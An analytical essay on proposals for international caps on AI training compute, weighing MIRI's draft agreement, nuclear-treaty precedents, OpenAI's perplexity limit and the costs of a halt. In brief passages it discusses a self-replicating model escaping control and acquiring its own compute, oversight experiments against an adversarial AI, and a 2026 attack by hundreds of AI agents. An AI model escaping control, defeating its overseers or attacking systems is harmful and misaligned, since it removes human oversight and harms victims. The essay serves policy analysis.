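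## What would a hard limit on AI development take, and is it worth the cost?

A country can slow AI development without first gaining a lead if its rivals slow down too. Some researchers therefore want a ceiling that would ban developers in every country from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. This would be stricter than existing compute thresholds, which let developers go ahead once they have tested and reported.

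### Four proposed ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared give a figure for a compute limit. The lowest, 10^24 FLOP, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025). That paper aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" and gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, although it also describes that figure as a trigger for closer scrutiny. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would allow up to 10^27 FLOP, as would physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

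The last column shows how many H100 chips, at 40% utilization, could reach each cap in a year.

| Proposal | Cap on total compute | Limit on speed or cluster size | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | More than 16 H100s only in monitored buildings | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, given as an example | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 80,000 |
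| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 80,000 |

If David Sacks is right that the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, the two highest caps would limit new training runs to roughly today's scale, and the lowest would limit them to about a thousandth of that.

A lower cap also requires more intrusive enforcement. Satellites can find a site with 80,000 chips. A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to spot because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Aguirre expects that enforcing the 10^27 cap would involve only a few large companies and not require access to their data or models. Under a cap of 10^24, governments would have to search for clusters the size of a container.

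Aguirre's speed limit applies to running models as well as training them. Under a cap on training alone, a developer could make up for less training with more inference.

### Sixteen chips for five years

MIRI's plan is the most detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only training techniques on an approved list. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit.

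The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, sustain about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% utilization, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. A hidden cluster of that size would need five years to reach the compute cap. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50% utilization and a lower numerical precision at which the chips run twice as fast.

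The margin is smaller for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had published the weights. No one could recall those copies, so the agreement would ban training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips could reach that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks under MIRI's assumptions. Limited memory gives some protection, since 16 H100s can hold only about 80 billion parameters during ordinary training. But methods that adjust a small part of a model need much less memory, and additional training has recently produced some of the largest gains in ability.

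Algorithmic progress would shrink both margins. The table shows how long it would be before a hidden 16-chip cluster could match an existing level of ability with a one-year run, assuming that better methods help small clusters as much as large ones.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Ability that now needs 10^24 FLOP | Ability that now needs 10^25 FLOP | Ability that now needs 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
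| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 10-fold | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.4 years | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| 1.2-fold, if research nearly stopped | 8.8 years | 21 years | 47 years |

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and only the bottom row comes close. Its plan therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the historical rate.

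Inspectors would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and encouraging whistleblowers. MIRI considers this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a new idea. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities, and someone would have to decide whether each of thousands of projects met that condition.

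One part of MIRI's plan is outdated. It would let companies keep running existing models, with inspectors checking only that nobody was training new ones. This made sense in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, Claude led 26% of the research at Anthropic by the company's own measure. If that figure means what it appears to, a halt that left such models running freely would let them continue much of that research. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, which MIRI considers much harder than checking for training.

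### Could governments lose the option?

Governments that do not want a ceiling today might want one later. Barnett, also at MIRI, asks what could make it impossible by then, and describes 15 pathways in four groups:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
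| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of inference | Training across scattered sites; failed research bans | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | Company lobbying; states refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

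So only some of the pathways can permanently remove the option. The most extreme is the release of a dangerous model that can copy itself and obtain its own computing power. Barnett cites a RAND study of possible countermeasures, such as shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but even those might fail.

Barnett's most important claim is that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return", so he wants governments to act early. For hardware, this is too strong if it means that governments would get no warning. They can track how many chips have no known owner, how large a model anyone has trained over the internet, and how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Governments could use these figures to judge whether restraint was becoming harder, though Barnett is right on the narrower point that they couldn't tell from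 them what level is too high.

The claim is stronger for dangerous models. Tests can reveal an ability only once the weights exist, as happened with Astra's hacking skills. Finding out then would be too late for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because no developer can prove it has deleted every copy.

The argument that a point of no return could arrive without warning has a weakness, which is that it applies equally well in any year. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then reported that it had seen no strong evidence of any. Someone could have argued then that the point of no return might be close and that nobody would see it coming. The argument shows that waiting for proof is risky, but not that the danger is near.

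It does support modest precautions, and those are what Barnett recommends for now. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report on their models' abilities, and start talks between the United States and China. Most of these would be useful even if nobody ever imposed a ceiling. But Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead, which would make them dependent on a few cloud companies.

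### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear agreements are the main precedent for controlling a dangerous technology with numerical limits. They depend on nuclear material being hard to obtain. The Korea Times opinion column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that 80% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4%.

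The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that these figures were about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs much less. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore uses seals and cameras as well as weighing. Scher and colleagues report that it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

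The dispute over significant quantities resembles the one over where to set a compute cap, but the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and design skill, and it has not fallen threefold every year. If it had, 8 kilograms in 1970 would have become less than a gram by 1979.

A limit on nuclear tests produced a longer argument. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the other's tests from earthquake sensors:

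magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

The value of a depends on the local rock. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which added roughly 0.35 to the magnitude of an explosion of the same size. With b at about 0.75, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like a 440-kiloton test on the Nevada scale. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists attributed the high estimates to the scale. In 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site from close by. The treaty took effect in 1990, sixteen years after the two governments signed it.

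Those sixteen years did little harm to the limit, because a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. Parties to an AI agreement would have similar arguments about how to convert power readings or chip-hours into FLOP. But a training run in a basement sends out no signal comparable to the seismic waves that sensors in other countries detect from an underground explosion.

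The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side could see the other's silos, submarines and airfields by satellite. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and that each side gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. It could also work despite some cheating, because 60 hidden warheads would have been only 1% of the permitted total. But a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement if it produced a superintelligence.

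Most people count the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, even though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which left. Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so the agreement they propose would have to do better than this treaty, the best-known precedent.

The draft's inspection rule looks too weak. The coalition's council would have to approve a surprise inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft does let both governments use their own intelligence services, which would matter more if the council deadlocked.

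Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Fewer factories make the most advanced ones, and chips, unlike uranium or plutonium, can be built to restrict their own use. Keep the Future Human describes chips that would connect only to approved partners, or would stop working after a set number of operations unless an authority renewed their license. But most of these mechanisms still need years of development, and negotiating the START treaty alone took nine years, on and off. If methods improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

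### A ceiling relative to people

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban needs a definition that officials can apply before anyone has built the system. The MIRI draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory can test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. An American law would also need foreign counterparts, since it could not stop a developer in another country.

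On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested measuring ability more directly in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue, unusually for the heads of an AI company, that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They would let the limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

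MIRI worries mainly that nobody knows how to align such a system, whereas Altman and Brockman's point would apply even after that problem was solved. People who cannot follow a system's reasoning can only accept or reject its advice, and they may have no good grounds for either. The oversight experiments by Engels and colleagues partly support this worry, since weaker overseers did worse as the gap in ability grew. But those overseers faced an opponent that was trying to win, and a system that aimed to be understood might help its overseers check its work.

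OpenAI proposes perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it would not go out of date when pre-training became more efficient. A better training method that lowers the loss also lowers the perplexity. Developers can also forecast loss from scaling laws, so they could stop a run before it passed the limit.

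A limit based on perplexity also has serious weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also gives no obvious point of comparison with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models already predicted the next token better than people did. A limit set relative to people would need some other test to measure human ability.

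The essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or the penalty for a violation, as Diario TI also points out. It says only that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For now the proposal is a statement of principle, though a significant one because it comes from a company whose business is building more capable models.

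### What a ceiling would cost

Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he still wants the US government to be able to halt the development of advanced systems temporarily for safety reasons. These positions are compatible because a government can stop one dangerous model without limiting all of them. Amodei also has a commercial interest in opposing a hard limit. His company, Anthropic, had gone public two weeks earlier, and a limit would hurt its shareholders.

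MIRI partly agrees with him on feasibility. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also say the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building up to one in stages, starting with exchanges of information. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the American and Chinese governments could come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

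The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to hard limits on AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare to limit the damage from accidents and misuse. They favor measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better tools for defenders. They think restricting who can have powerful AI is hard to enforce and makes society fragile, because if protection depends on keeping the technology in a few hands, one leak can defeat it and nobody else will have prepared.

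The incidents of 2026 give this position some support. Hugging Face caught and contained an attack by hundreds of AI agents before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. But neither of the two victims that Anthropic first contacted had noticed anything. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defense, and that defenders may not get the time they need. Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from, so whether it is enough depends on how quickly AI could become able to cause harms that they can't. The Korea Times column supports the gradual view, arguing that slow experiments and physical production will limit even a very intelligent system.

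Surveillance and concentrated power would be further drawbacks of a hard limit. Under MIRI's plan, two governments would approve training runs, keep registers of chips and monitor where researchers work. A limit would also protect today's leading companies, which could keep selling models trained above it while newcomers could not legally train a rival.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This reply is strong if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners. If it is decades away, the public would live with the surveillance for years with little benefit. Narrow legal powers and open reporting would help, but the plan would still depend on governments giving up the monitoring once the danger had passed.

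Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on estimates of risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, 60 million more people would die over the decade. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the halt would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many. Anyone who puts that chance at 10%, a figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, and believes that a halt would cut it by at least a tenth should favor the halt. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

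The assumption about medicine is invented, and exemptions for drug discovery could make the loss much smaller. The assumption that a halt would reduce the risk at all also needs defending. If law-abiding developers stopped and a secret government project continued, the first superintelligence might be built by people who face less outside scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic does now.
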